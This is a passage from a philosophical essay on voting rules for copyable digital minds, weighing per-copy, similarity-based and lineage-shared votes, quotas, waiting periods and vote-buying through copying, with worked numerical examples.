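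The reason for merging Anna and Betty also doesn't apply to voting. Punishing only one of them would not deter the other, but an election gives us no similar reason to merge people who want the same thing. Under this rule, a thousand volunteers who care only that malaria ends, not who ends it, would share one vote, while a thousand selfish people would have a thousand. The rule does help with Dr. Evil. His copies are more dangerous if they would be happy for any Dr. Evil to rule the world, and in that case they count as one. If each wants to rule personally, they count separately but work against each other.

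### Counting roles

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, needed a unit for forecasting rather than for punishment. He defines digital minds by observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious. He distinguishes four quantities that a forecaster might estimate: the number of individuals, the amount of cognitive work they do, their significance for welfare and their effect on society.

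Shiller mainly estimates the number of individuals, but he counts them by the roles they fill. If one AI model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred different people, he counts a hundred minds, because users encounter that many. His main conclusion is that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050.

His first method estimates demand for uses such as companions, assistants and robot workers. It gives a median of 4.82 million digital minds in 2030 and 253 million in 2035. The 2030 estimate is very uncertain, since the top of its 95 percent range is 2.26 billion, about 470 times the median. His second method starts from the supply of AI chips. He assumes that digital minds use 0.01 percent of the available computing power, which gives 44 million in 2030 under a moderate forecast.

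The unit also affects which minds make up most of the total. The most numerous kinds of mind in Shiller's forecasts include characters in simulations, many of which would exist only briefly or run only occasionally. When he weights each mind by its running time and by how strongly it shows the defining traits, virtual friends and robot pets become the largest groups at the median. One vote per role would therefore give a lot of power to minds that rarely run.

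Counting by descent could go to the opposite extreme. Suppose a company deploys a million companions from one trained model, and each spends years with a different user. If the trained model was already a mind, all million belong to one lineage, however different they have become. If each became a mind only through its own experiences, there are a million lineages. (Human identical twins do not raise this problem, because the embryo that split to form them had no mind to copy.)

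### Counting by similarity

A fifth approach is to count differences between minds. Merging only exact duplicates would be useless, because Dr. Evil gave each copy a unique experience. Kent reaches the same conclusion about value. He imagines two runs of Alice's life that differ only in a brief glitch, such as a slightly different shade of colour at one point in her visual field. If a perfect repeat adds nothing, a nearly perfect one can hardly add much. Anyone who discounts identical lives therefore has to discount nearly identical ones too, which requires a measure of the distance between two lives.

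In the replies to Dai's story about Dr. Evil, a commenter called Blueberry suggested measuring the distance between copies by hours of unique experience. A 34-year-old has had about 300,000 hours of experience. If her clone has had one hour that she has not, the clone would count as 1/300,000 of a person.

Suppose Clara made her copies at that age and a year of 8,760 hours has passed. The lineage has 300,000 shared hours, plus one year for Clara, one for Flora, and one that Dora and Edith have in common. That makes 326,280 different hours, against 308,760 for someone of the same age without copies, so the lineage counts as about 1.06 people. After another 34 years or so, it would count as two.

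Blueberry then pointed out that Dr. Evil could cheat by giving ten trillion clones one unique hour each. At 300,000 hours per person, those hours would count for only about 33 million people. To match a population of eight billion, he would need 2,400 trillion unique hours, which he could get by running a trillion copies for 100 days each. With faster computers, this might not take long. The rule also gives a 68-year-old twice the vote of a 34-year-old, even if nobody has copies.

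Blueberry next proposed counting everyone with the same *utility function*, a complete ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them, as one individual. Clara, Dora and Edith would together count once, and Flora would count once. Blueberry argued that Dr. Evil could then gain voting weight only by changing what his copies want, and then they would not all want something evil.

However, he could vary the copies' preferences about things that don't matter to him. One copy might prefer tea to coffee, and another blue curtains to green. Forty such yes-or-no preferences give about 1.1 trillion combinations, so he could give a trillion copies different utility functions while every one of them still wanted him to win. Officials could respond by ignoring small differences, or by comparing only the preferences that bear on the election. But the second remedy would merge all of A's supporters,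 even people who had never met.

The most serious problem with counting by similarity is that it would also reduce the weight of ordinary people who resemble each other. A commenter who summarised the proposals noted that normal human majorities would become minorities too. When another reader suggested giving more weight to minds that differed from those already counted, Tiiba compared this to an election with "one party, one vote", in which a tiny fringe group would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. JoshuaZ asked whether identical twins who grew up together should count for less than two unrelated people.

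Discounting votes for even slight similarity can reverse an election. One simple formula divides each person's vote by the sum of her similarities to all voters, including herself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two exact copies then have half a vote each, as intended. But suppose 60 A supporters are 1 percent similar to each other, and 40 B supporters are not similar to anyone else. Each A supporter's vote is divided by 1.59, so A's total falls to 37.7 and B wins with 40.

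Kent warns against applying this kind of discount to existing humans. He fears that arguments for doing so would be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise some disfavoured group. He suggests that any sensible measure should treat the distance between two living people as infinite, but admits that this may not hold for every future population. If the range of possible lives is limited in the right mathematical sense, a large enough population must contain two lives that are as close as we like, even if neither is a copy of the other.

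Officials could protect human majorities by comparing minds only within a lineage. Strangers who agreed would keep their full votes, while Dora and Edith would count for less than Clara and Flora. Officials would need a record of descent as well as a measure of similarity, and Dr. Evil could still try to manufacture differences. He might also avoid copying by training a new AI system on Clara's diaries and recordings until it thought and voted as she did. The system would not be a copy, because nobody had duplicated her mind's state, so it would start its own lineage even if it resembled Clara more closely than Flora does.

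## One vote for every copy

Per-copy weighting avoids most of the measurements that other ways of counting require. Officials have to know how many separate minds there are, but not who descends from whom or how closely they resemble each other. There is also an argument from fairness, which has three premises:

1. Each copy is a separate subject, with as much at stake in a collective decision as anyone else.
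2. Subjects with equal stakes should have an equal say.
3. How a subject came into existence makes no difference to its status.

The first two premises imply that each copy should have a full vote, and the third is a reason not to make an exception for minds that began as duplicates. If the argument works, B deserves to win by 61 to 60 after one B supporter makes 21 copies of herself, because more minds would have to live with a result they didn't want if A took office.

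### From having a stake to having a vote

The first premise is most plausible for copies that have diverged, since two minds in exactly the same state might share one stream of experience. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company, OpenMind, that combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers to build an emulated human mind named Emma. OpenMind deletes many versions of Emma while training her to be safe and useful. Bradley and Saad regard these versions as distinct persons and think deleting them plausibly wrongs each one.

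Bradley and Saad also argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma by disenfranchising her. She can't vote, own property or sign contracts of her own accord, and OpenMind stops her from developing political views in case they annoy its customers. They say that rational agents with her abilities have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect them. Appointing an officer inside OpenMind to defend her welfare would not be enough, because she also lives under laws and political systems that OpenMind does not control.

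This is a good argument against giving copies no vote, but it does not show that each copy should have a full one. Someone with 1/22 of a vote still has a say, though a small one. A defender of the second premise could add that if two people have the same interest in a decision, anyone who wants to give one of them less power owes her an explanation. That seems right, but there may be one, such as the need to stop people from buying elections.

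Basing votes on stakes may also justify giving fast minds too many votes. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 4,000 years between elections held four years apart. If a larger stake earned a larger say, that mind might deserve a thousand votes, and humans could lose control of elections even if nobody made a copy.

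Defenders can avoid this by saying that everyone with enough at stake gets exactly one vote. In ordinary elections, a 20-year-old and a 90-year-old each get one vote, even though the 20-year-old will probably live with the result for much longer. But if people with unequal stakes can get equal votes, the reason must be something other than the size of their stakes, such as equal respect. Defenders would then have to show that equal respect requires a vote for each copy.

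Membership matters as well as stakes. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher says that rights come from sentience and interests, but he separates the rights he has everywhere as a person from the political rights that people associate with citizenship. A tourist in Paris has an interest in French traffic law but no vote on it. A citizen's copy would be hard to exclude on this ground, though, because it starts with the citizen's language, friendships and knowledge of the country.

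Officials may also be unsure whether a copy has any interests. Bradley and Saad argue that even a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like a human's would require OpenMind to justify how it treats her. That standard is too low for voting. Treating an unconscious program kindly usually requires little sacrifice, but giving votes to a million unconscious programs would take power away from people who do have interests.

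To support the third premise, defenders can cite Bostrom and Shulman's principle that origin makes no difference to moral status. Immediately after the copying, the original and her copies function alike and have the same kind of experience, so they have equal moral status. This counts against a law that would let only the original vote.

Bostrom and Shulman consider possible exceptions to their non-discrimination principles. For example, the philosopher Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, which would explain why a human baby matters more than its mental abilities alone would suggest. But Warren also thinks that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status, so her view would not demote an adult copy. The third premise therefore looks secure. The step from equal status to equal votes is weaker, and Bostrom and Shulman do not take it. They point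 out that we might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient, who would benefit more, without thinking that an older patient has a lower status.

### Buying a majority

The main objection to per-copy weighting is that anyone who can pay for enough copies can manufacture a majority. A rich candidate could pay for copies of her most loyal supporter instead of copying herself. In the country where ten million voters split 50.5 to 49.5 percent, she would need 100,001 copies to overturn the result. These would cost about £1 billion at £10,000 each, but only about £1 million at £10 each, which is less than many election campaigns cost.

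Per-copy weighting could also shift power when nobody is trying to rig an election. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of existing electorates. A mind that spent all its income on copies would gain votes over one that spent some of it on leisure.

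Rival factions might also copy themselves in self-defence. If 60 supporters of A and 40 supporters of B each make 99 copies of themselves, the vote is 6,000 to 4,000. By homogeneity, A still wins, but there are 9,900 more minds to support, and neither side can safely stop copying while the other continues.

A defender can accept all of this and still deny that it is a reason to discount anyone's vote. Once the copies exist, they have lives of their own to protect, and a majority of them is a real majority. If the buyer did something wrong, she did it when she made them. Each copy votes as it thinks best, unlike a voter who has been bribed, though the buyer did choose whose judgement to multiply.

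This reply shifts the problem from how minds are counted to how they are created. Bostrom and Shulman present a choice between changing one-person-one-vote democracy and regulating the creation of minds, and anyone who wants to keep one vote for every copy has to choose regulation.

Bostrom and Shulman's idea of limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies is a compromise between the two, but it penalises minds that broke no law. Under China's one-child policy, many children born without permission could not get household registration, which made it hard for them to attend school or see a doctor. Few people would now defend treating children this way to deter their parents.

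But copying raises a problem that illegal births do not. If a buyer's copies win the election, they can pardon her and repeal the law she broke, so the threat of punishment may not deter her. Denying her copies the vote prevents them from deciding the election. That is a strong reason for a temporary limit, but a permanent one would leave the copies under other people's rule for life because of somebody else's crime.

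### How quickly digital minds could outnumber humans

The problem's urgency depends partly on how fast the population could grow. Caviola and Saad asked their 67 experts about this in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

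Respondents had to consider only digital minds that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. For this question, they also had to assume that someone would create the first one by 2040, using machine learning. They estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the *welfare capacity* of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity is the capacity to be better or worse off in ways that matter morally.

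| Human population matched | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out people who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected fast growth pointed out that anyone with enough computing power to train a digital mind could probably run many copies immediately. One respondent assumed that each mind would need about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly as many as a human brain. A trillion minds would need 10²⁷, and the respondent thought this much effective computing power might be available when the first digital mind arrives. Others expected shortages of energy or money, government limits, or a lack of demand to slow growth.

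These are forecasts of total welfare capacity, not of the number of voters. A single mind with the welfare capacity of 500 humans would count 500 times in the survey but have one vote under per-copy weighting. Most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years, so the figures may still be a rough guide to the number of minds. But Caviola and Saad could not find a suitable rule for deciding where one digital mind ends and another begins, and left the matter open. Respondents also expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited during the first decade, so a large population of digital minds might not be allowed to vote.

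Even so, a trillion is more than 100 times the present human population. If the median forecast is roughly right, a society that starts debating copies' votes when the first digital mind appears could have less than two decades to settle the question.

### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying by imagining a machine that turns garden waste into a human baby every few minutes. If some people used it to have enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Governments would probably restrict the machine's use, even though restrictions on human reproduction now seem an invasion of liberty. They might set a quota of permits, or require prospective parents to deposit a bond large enough to meet each child's needs.

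A bond would protect the welfare budget better than it would protect elections. It would stop people from making copies they could not support, but anyone rich enough to pay it could still make copies to win votes. A copy able to earn its own living might need only a small bond.

A quota limits how far copying can change a result. If each person may make one copy, and only B's supporters do so, 40 B supporters become 80 and beat 60 A supporters. More generally, if each person may make q copies, a minority can win this way only if it starts with more than 1/(q + 2) of the vote. That threshold is one-third for a quota of one and less than 5 percent for a quota of 21.

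This assumes that copies have no permits of their own. If every mind may make one copy, the first copy can make a second, the second can make a third, and so on without limit. The quota must therefore apply to the whole lineage, so officials need a record of descent after all. A lineage quota also leaves most copies without the right to reproduce, though they have the same moral status as an original who had that right.

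Enforcing any limit on copying could require a lot of surveillance. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that examines a computer, reports any crime and discards its memories of everything else. For elections alone, officials might rely on the electoral register instead, because a copy hidden on a private computer has no effect on the result until it tries to vote. But officials would have to decide whether to register illegal copies that came forward. Registering them would defeat the limit, while refusing would leave some minds without a vote.

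### Waiting for a vote

A waiting period would let people make copies freely but delay the copies' votes. The voting age, which is 18 in most countries, is a weak precedent for this delay. It exists because children are not yet ready to make political decisions, but a copy of a 40-year-old is as mature as the original on its first day.

Immigration is a closer comparison. Adult immigrants are competent to vote and have a stake in the country where they live, but most countries make them wait several years for citizenship. While they wait, many can vote in the country they came from, but a copy would have no other country to vote in.

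A waiting period makes it more expensive to buy an election at short notice. If running a copy costs £1,000 a year, running 100,001 copies costs about £274,000 for one day and £1.8 billion for 18 years. The delay also gives everyone else time to notice and respond. But a copy that earns £1,000 a year covers its own running costs, so a patient buyer might get her majority for almost nothing.

Officials would also have to decide whether to measure a mind's age in calendar years or in the years it experiences. A mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences 18 years in less than a week. If the law counts calendar years, that mind has to wait 18,000 years of its own time to turn 18.

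Fast growth makes a long waiting period hard to reconcile with the case for per-copy weighting. If a population of copies doubles every year and none of them dies, an 18-year wait means that only about one copy in 262,000 can vote at any time. The wait protects existing voters only by excluding almost every copy, which conflicts with the second premise.

### Copies and children

Human groups also gain votes by having children, and nobody reduces the votes of a group with a high birth rate. One reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* asked why Dr. Evil's population growth was any less legitimate than the growth of other groups in earlier centuries. The commenter Gunnar_Zarncke answered that Dr. Evil did it intentionally. Another commenter, Jiro, objected that past mass murders were also intentional, yet nobody corrects today's population for them. Gunnar_Zarncke clarified that the relevant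 intention was to gain a larger share of the count.

A rule against bad intentions would not solve the problem, though many people would probably agree that cheating matters. Another commenter imagined an innocent scientist who splits himself into trillions of copies, each of which tests a different hypothesis, and merges or discards them when he has the answer. If an election took place during this work, he would win it by accident.

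A better reason to treat copies differently is that children often disagree with their parents. Suppose each new voter in a two-candidate contest has a probability p of voting as its maker does. On average, each one shifts the margin toward the maker's candidate by 2p − 1 votes. The table shows how many new voters a B supporter would need to make to overturn A's original lead of 60 to 40.

| Chance that each new voter agrees with its maker | Average gain per new voter | New voters needed for B to lead on average |
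|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 vote | 21 |
| 90% | 0.8 votes | 26 |
| 70% | 0.4 votes | 51 |
| 50% | None | No number is enough |

Fresh copies belong in the first row. If children agree with their parents 70 percent of the time, a parent would need 51 children and would then have to wait 18 years. In practice, a group can gain power through births only if thousands of parents separately decide to have children, who then make up their own minds. One person with enough money could gain the same power in an afternoon by making copies.

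The comparison with births therefore supports counting copies who have lived independently for a long time more than counting new ones. For the same reason, a short wait might achieve little. If a year of separate life reduced the chance of agreement from 100 to 90 percent, a buyer would need only five more copies.

### Requiring copies to diverge

Officials could instead give a copy a vote only once it had become different enough from its original. This would address the worry that a new copy's ballot merely repeats an opinion already counted. But if the test concerned political opinions, a copy that honestly agreed with its original would never qualify, while one that pretended to disagree would. Such a test would also undermine the secret ballot and impose a requirement that human voters don't face, since two sisters can both vote without proving that they disagree.

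Officials could test a copy's experiences instead of its opinions. If they measured how long those experiences lasted, the test would be another waiting period. If they looked for differences in content, a buyer could meet the requirement by sending her copies to different cities for a month, without changing how they vote.

Some copies might also keep voting alike however much their lives diverged, because their goals do not refer to the individual who has them. The volunteers who care only that malaria ends have a goal of this kind, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that people could copy AI systems with such goals.

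### Copying before an election and merging afterwards

Copies could also be temporary. Suppose a woman makes 21 copies of herself on Wednesday, all 22 vote on Thursday, and on Friday they merge into a single mind with all their memories. One commenter on Dai's story expected people to split and merge like this routinely.

Defenders of per-copy weighting have a principled reason not to count all these votes, because their argument depends on what each copy has at stake. Only one mind will live under the new government from Friday onwards, so the woman would have used 22 votes to protect one future. A terminally ill voter may also die before the winner takes office and still has a full vote, but nobody becomes terminally ill to gain extra votes, and checking each voter's life expectancy would be cruel.

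A law might therefore require copies to exist for six months before an election and six months after it. Officials could check the first condition against a register of copies. The second is harder to enforce, because officials cannot remove a secret ballot after they have counted it. They could keep copies' ballots sealed for six months, but a close election would then have no winner until the ballots were opened. They could also fine the merged mind, but that would not change the result.

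If the buyer deletes her copies instead of merging them, she commits an offence much worse than electoral fraud. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive fusion with another mind, but not wholesale deletion. Deleting 21 unwilling copies on Friday would then be 21 killings, which the law should forbid whether or not there was an election.

A minimum lifespan would also exclude minds that had no part in any scheme. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could lead companies to replace outdated digital minds so often that many would live only briefly. Those minds might never qualify for a vote, although they would have an urgent reason to want one, since a new government might stop companies from deleting them.

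### Choosing what the voters want

Shulman and Bostrom also discuss keeping one vote per copy but influencing how the copies vote. To protect humans when digital minds greatly outnumber them, society might create a supermajority of happy digital minds that want to preserve humans' rights and property. The rich candidate who copies her most loyal supporter uses the same method, but most humans would probably support using it for this purpose.

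Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people would object to parents who engineered a child's opinions in such detail. They reply that a programmer may have no default option, since every way of building a digital mind gives it some preferences. They also think that a designer might be able to add respect for humans without causing inner conflict, whereas an engineered child might have to suppress other desires.

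Bradley and Saad are more doubtful. OpenMind cannot give Emma the right values when it creates her, so it shapes them through long training that involves deception and what Bradley and Saad call brainwashing. They also argue that a mind like Emma's should have a chance to reflect on its values and perhaps change them. If designers allow this, they cannot guarantee how the supermajority will vote. If they prevent it, the new voters can only repeat the designers' choice, so the designers get one vote for every voter they can afford to create.

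## One vote shared by a lineage

A government could stop people from manufacturing votes without restricting copying, by requiring each person to share a single vote with all of their copies. W(n) would then stay at 1 however many copies a person made.

One of two informal versions of this proposal comes from *Ideas wanted*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about democracy among "ems", human minds running as software. A participant suggested that everyone who has a vote now should keep it, and that anyone who makes a copy should split their voting power with the copy.

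Roger Dearnaley proposes the other version in *3. Uploading*. He would give one vote to "the original biological individual". If uploading destroys the brain, the upload inherits the vote. If the brain survives, the person, the upload and any later copies share the vote. Dearnaley leaves open how they should divide it. In *After Alignment*, Dearnaley and Herd trace the series that contains this post to background material for Dearnaley's unpublished science-fiction trilogy.

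Dearnaley argues that uploads would have ordinary human desires and would resent being second-class citizens, so they need rights. But he thinks the human sense of fairness works only if we can count people, which is easy if we count originals. His rule also covers an AI model trained to imitate one person very accurately, because he thinks the method of uploading hardly matters. A trained imitation of Clara would therefore share her vote instead of starting a new lineage.

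Under his rule, the copies also share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, which is much harder to accept than sharing a vote. If 22 copies share one unit of moral worth, torturing all of them is no worse than torturing one person. Sharing a vote doesn't imply this, because voting weight and moral weight can differ.

If a lineage shared one vote, there would also be no need to license copies for the sake of elections. A participant in *Ideas wanted* feared that licensing would produce either a huge majority of copies without votes or an illegal underworld that the government brutally repressed.

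### Two ways to divide the vote

Under *equal redivision*, the living members of a lineage share one vote equally, so each of n members has 1/n of a vote.

Under *division at branching*, a mind that copies itself splits only its own share. If a mind with share s becomes m minds, each gets s/m. Those shares add up to s, and nobody else's share changes, so the lineage's total stays 1.

The two methods give the same result when everyone in a lineage votes alike, but not when its members disagree. Suppose Ruth makes a copy, Rose, and each has half a vote. After some years apart, Ruth supports A and Rose supports B. Rose then makes nine copies of herself, who all support B.

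| | Ruth's share, for A | Rose's side, for B | Each mind on Rose's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Rose copies herself | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Afterwards, equal redivision | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/11 |
| Afterwards, division at branching | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/20 |

Equal redivision recreates the copying problem within the lineage, because every copy counts equally and the side with more copies wins. Ruth's lineage has only one vote, but the effect adds up across lineages. In a country of 100 lineages like hers, the election starts as a 50–50 tie. If the B supporter in every lineage then makes nine copies, B wins by about 91 to 9 under equal redivision, while division at branching preserves the tie.

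The participant who suggested dividing votes claimed that, if copies start with their makers' opinions, "the political landscape only moves when someone changes their mind". This is true under division at branching but not under equal redivision, where Rose's copying shifts 9/22 of a vote from A to B though neither she nor Ruth has changed her mind.

In fact, the claim can hold in general only under division at branching. Suppose copying must never change a candidate's total as long as the copies vote as their maker does. If Ruth is A's only supporter in the whole country, A's total is simply her share, so her share must stay the same when Rose copies herself. Anyone could be in Ruth's position, so Rose's copying must leave everybody else's share alone. If Rose is instead B's only supporter, the same reasoning shows that she and her copies must together keep exactly the share she had before.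 (This assumes that shares depend on who copied whom, not on how people vote.)

The argument does not determine how Rose and her copies divide their half. If she makes all nine copies at once, each of the ten minds gets 1/20. If she makes them one at a time and splits her remaining share equally with each, the first copy gets 1/4, while Rose and the ninth copy get 1/1,024 each. The first copy then has 256 times as much voting power as Rose, which seems arbitrary. Officials could reduce the problem by treating all the copies she makes in the same month as a single batch, since those copies would have had little time to start disagreeing.

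Division at branching requires a complete, dated family tree, while equal redivision requires only a count of living members. But that count is easy to inflate. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that someone who wants many duplicates could save money by running them at a tenth or a hundredth of normal speed. Under equal redivision, nine very slow copies would give Rose the same advantage as nine fast ones. If stored backups counted as members, she could get that advantage without running any copies.

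### Letting the lineage decide

A lineage could also reach a decision internally and cast one whole vote. If it decides by majority, the incentive to copy is even stronger. Ruth and Rose start with one internal vote each. If Rose makes one copy, her side wins two to one and controls the entire vote. The same copy would give her side two-thirds of the vote under equal redivision and leave it at one-half under division at branching.

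Internal majorities can also distort the national result. Suppose 100 lineages have 11 members each. In 51 of them, six members support B and five support A, and in the other 49 everyone supports A. If each lineage votes for its majority's choice, B wins by 51 to 49 with the support of only 306 of the 1,100 minds. If each member instead casts 1/11 of a vote, A wins by about 72 to 28.

A lineage could avoid both problems by choosing one member at random to cast the vote, with each member's chance equal to its share under division at branching. On average, the candidates would get the same totals as if each member had cast its share of the vote separately. Taking turns would be less satisfactory in a large lineage, because with 22 members and an election every four years, each member would vote once in 88 years.

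A mind could settle these rules before it copied itself, when there was no one else to disagree. All its copies would remember accepting them. But an agreement that one woman made at 30 might later bind copies of her who had lived apart for fifty years and could no longer stand each other.

### Merging, deletion and theft

If copies share one vote, a being gains no voting weight by splitting before an election and merging after it. When the copies merge, their shares add up to one vote again. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *how robots and monsters might break*, calls a being that can split and merge this way a "fission/fusion monster". Dearnaley expects that copies could merge effectively after minutes, days or even months apart.

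Deletion is harder to handle because, under equal redivision, the survivors in a lineage gain whenever another member dies. If someone deleted Ruth, Rose's side would get the whole vote. Officials could prevent this by letting a dead member's share lapse, as a human's vote does at death.

Letting a copy's share of the vote lapse when it ceases to exist would penalise people who make temporary copies for innocent reasons. Schwitzgebel describes an idea from the economist Robin Hanson in which someone facing a difficult decision makes a thousand duplicates, lets them think about it at length, and follows their advice if most of them agree. When the duplicates ceased to exist, the original would be left with 1/1,001 of a vote. Officials could return a copy's share if it merged back into its maker but not if it was deleted, which would also give people a reason to merge with their copies instead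 of deleting them.

Copying could also become a way to take votes from opponents. Bostrom and Shulman warn that whoever controls a computer could copy a digital mind against its will, and that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. Suppose B's campaign steals the file of a digital mind who supports A, makes 99 copies and locks them up where they cannot vote. If the original must share one vote equally with her copies, she has only 1/100 of a vote left.

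Officials could defeat this scheme by leaving her vote whole until another copy registers. They could not safely give a new vote to each stolen copy they rescued, because people would then stage thefts of their own minds.

### Small votes, twins and children

If a lineage shares one vote, each member's share shrinks as the lineage grows. Schwitzgebel considers letting each AI person duplicate itself only once a year, but points out that the AI population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. Each member of a lineage that doubled every year for ten years would have 1/1,024 of a vote.

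A defender can reply that copies accept a smaller vote when they choose to copy themselves. This reply works well under division at branching. A copy inherits its maker's memories, so it remembers every decision to copy in its own line of descent, and if all the copying was voluntary, only those decisions reduce its vote. Under equal redivision, though, Ruth's vote falls from 1/2 to 1/11 because of a decision Rose made after they separated. Even under division at branching, the reply is less convincing when a choice a copy made in its first life keeps its vote smaller for centuries.

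Dividing a vote is more reasonable than dividing most other rights. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI woman, Shriya-1, who makes a duplicate, Shriya-2. He thinks half of Shriya-1's money should probably go to Shriya-2, but that Shriya-2 probably deserves as much right to rescue, healthcare, legal protection and free speech as Shriya-1. Votes are like money because doubling Shriya-1's share would reduce everyone else's proportion, whereas letting Shriya-2 speak freely would not reduce anyone else's freedom of speech.

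A fraction of a vote is also useful however small it is, unlike a fraction of an operation. A participant in *Ideas wanted* pointed out that if someone with 100 clones had to divide a guaranteed minimum income among them, each might get too little to survive on.

Schwitzgebel also says that Shriya-2 is not fully equal to Shriya-1 without citizenship or a vote. Sharing one vote makes the two equal to each other, but each has half as much say as Shriya's partner, Alaleh, who has no duplicates.

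This inequality matters most when copies have interests in common. Suppose a country has 1,000 lineages, ten with 1,000 members each and the rest with one. The ten large lineages contain 91 percent of the country's minds but have 1 percent of its votes. If the other 990 voted to legalize deleting unprofitable copies, they would win by 990 to 10. A country with shared votes would therefore need protections for copies' basic rights that an ordinary majority could not change.

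If someone copied a five-year-old girl, the two girls would reach 18 having spent 13 years apart. They would have formed their political opinions separately, much as identical twins do, but Dearnaley's rule would give them one vote between them because there was one biological original. Identical twins each have a vote. They differ from the girls in that the embryo that split to form them had no mind to copy, but that difference does not justify the rule in a case like this.

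Parents do not have to share their votes with their children. There is reason to treat copying differently, both because copies agree with each other more closely and because copying is faster. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it could compress population changes that take humans several centuries into part of one lifetime. The human population took more than 200 years to double three times, from one billion to eight billion. A population in which everyone, including the copies, made one copy a year could do the same in three years.

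This is a good reason to have a special rule for new copies, but a weak reason to keep applying it to someone who has lived separately for forty years.

### Who gets the first vote

Any rule for dividing votes needs a starting point, and *Ideas wanted* uses the votes that people have on the day its proposal takes effect. Someone who already had 21 copies with full voting rights would permanently keep 22 votes in her lineage, while someone who made 21 copies a day later would have one vote to share with them. People would rush to copy themselves before the deadline. Schwitzgebel describes a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for an election, and a fixed starting date would let him keep their votes permanently.

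Dearnaley's rule avoids the rush because it counts biological originals, however many copies exist when the law changes. It also gives each human child a new vote. But it means taking votes away from any copies who already have them, which might be difficult if there are many of them.

The starting point matters for representation as well as for voting. Schwitzgebel also imagines Robo-Elon making his duplicates the day before a census. Suppose two regions, north and south, each have 400 people and four of the eight seats in a parliament. If a northerner makes 800 copies and the census counts them all, the north has 1,200 residents to the south's 400 and gets six seats. The copies share a single vote, but everyone else in the north now has more influence. The census would also have to count each lineage once, at least when allocating seats.

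A newly designed mind has no biological original, so Dearnaley's rule gives it nothing to inherit. He offers the rule only for uploads and says that AI systems are a different case. Joanna Bryson (2026) would exclude AI systems altogether. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so giving any artefact legal personhood would break justice and democracy. She is particularly concerned about artefacts that people can manufacture and quickly replicate.

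Fast replication is a good reason not to give each instance of an AI model its own vote, but it does not rule out one vote shared by all the model's instances. The manufacture of new models is a bigger problem for a shared vote, because a company that could not gain votes by running more instances could still gain them by designing more models.

One response is to give each model a single vote, shared by all its instances and successors. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for this by suggesting that related AI instances may have collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or reputation. They observe that two such instances could be more alike than one human is at two distant times in her life. But a woman does not have to share a vote with her younger self, since she has a full vote at 20 and another at 70 even if she has changed completely in between.

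Sharing by model could also leave digital minds with almost no political power. If a billion of them came from ten models, they would have ten votes, against billions for humans. If they came from a thousand models, they would have a thousand votes, even though their numbers and needs were the same. It is hard to see why a mind's political power should depend on how many models the industry happened to train.

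AI systems might also have children. Schwitzgebel imagines that Shriya and Alaleh create an infant AI by blending their initial parameters, adding some variation, and raising it slowly to adulthood. This is much more like having a human child than like copying, so the infant has a good claim to a new vote. But he also imagines a library of ready-made toddlers and adolescents, which parents could alter slightly before bringing them to life. If these also got new votes, a rich buyer could order a million obedient adolescents and gain a million votes after a year or two.

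Schwitzgebel suggests making AI reproduction about as expensive and slow as human reproduction, but acknowledges that AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive. The restriction would be milder if it applied only to new votes. People could still make new minds quickly and cheaply, but those minds would have to share their makers' votes. A mind would get its own vote only if making it had been about as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a child.

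### Giving full votes back

The obvious answer to the complaint about long-separated copies is to restore their full votes once they have diverged enough. This could happen gradually. Let d be the degree of restoration, from 0 for a new copy to 1 for someone who counts as a completely separate person. If each member of a lineage of n starts with 1/n of a vote and gets back a fraction d of what is missing, the lineage's total is

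W(n) = 1 + d(n − 1).

Setting d to 0 gives per-lineage weighting, and setting it to 1 gives per-copy weighting. In the election that A leads by 60 to 40, a B supporter's lineage needs more than 21 votes for B to win, so d times her number of copies must exceed 20.

| Degree of restoration | Copies needed for B to win |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 10% | 201 |
| 1% | 2,001 |

The table assumes that the copies still vote together. If their politics had diverged, many of their votes would cancel out, and she would gain much less. But her copies could pass a test of divergence and still be loyal to B. A participant in *Ideas wanted* expected evolutionary pressure to favour ems that did not diverge. With restoration, that pressure would favour lineages whose members differed in whatever officials measured but voted the same way.

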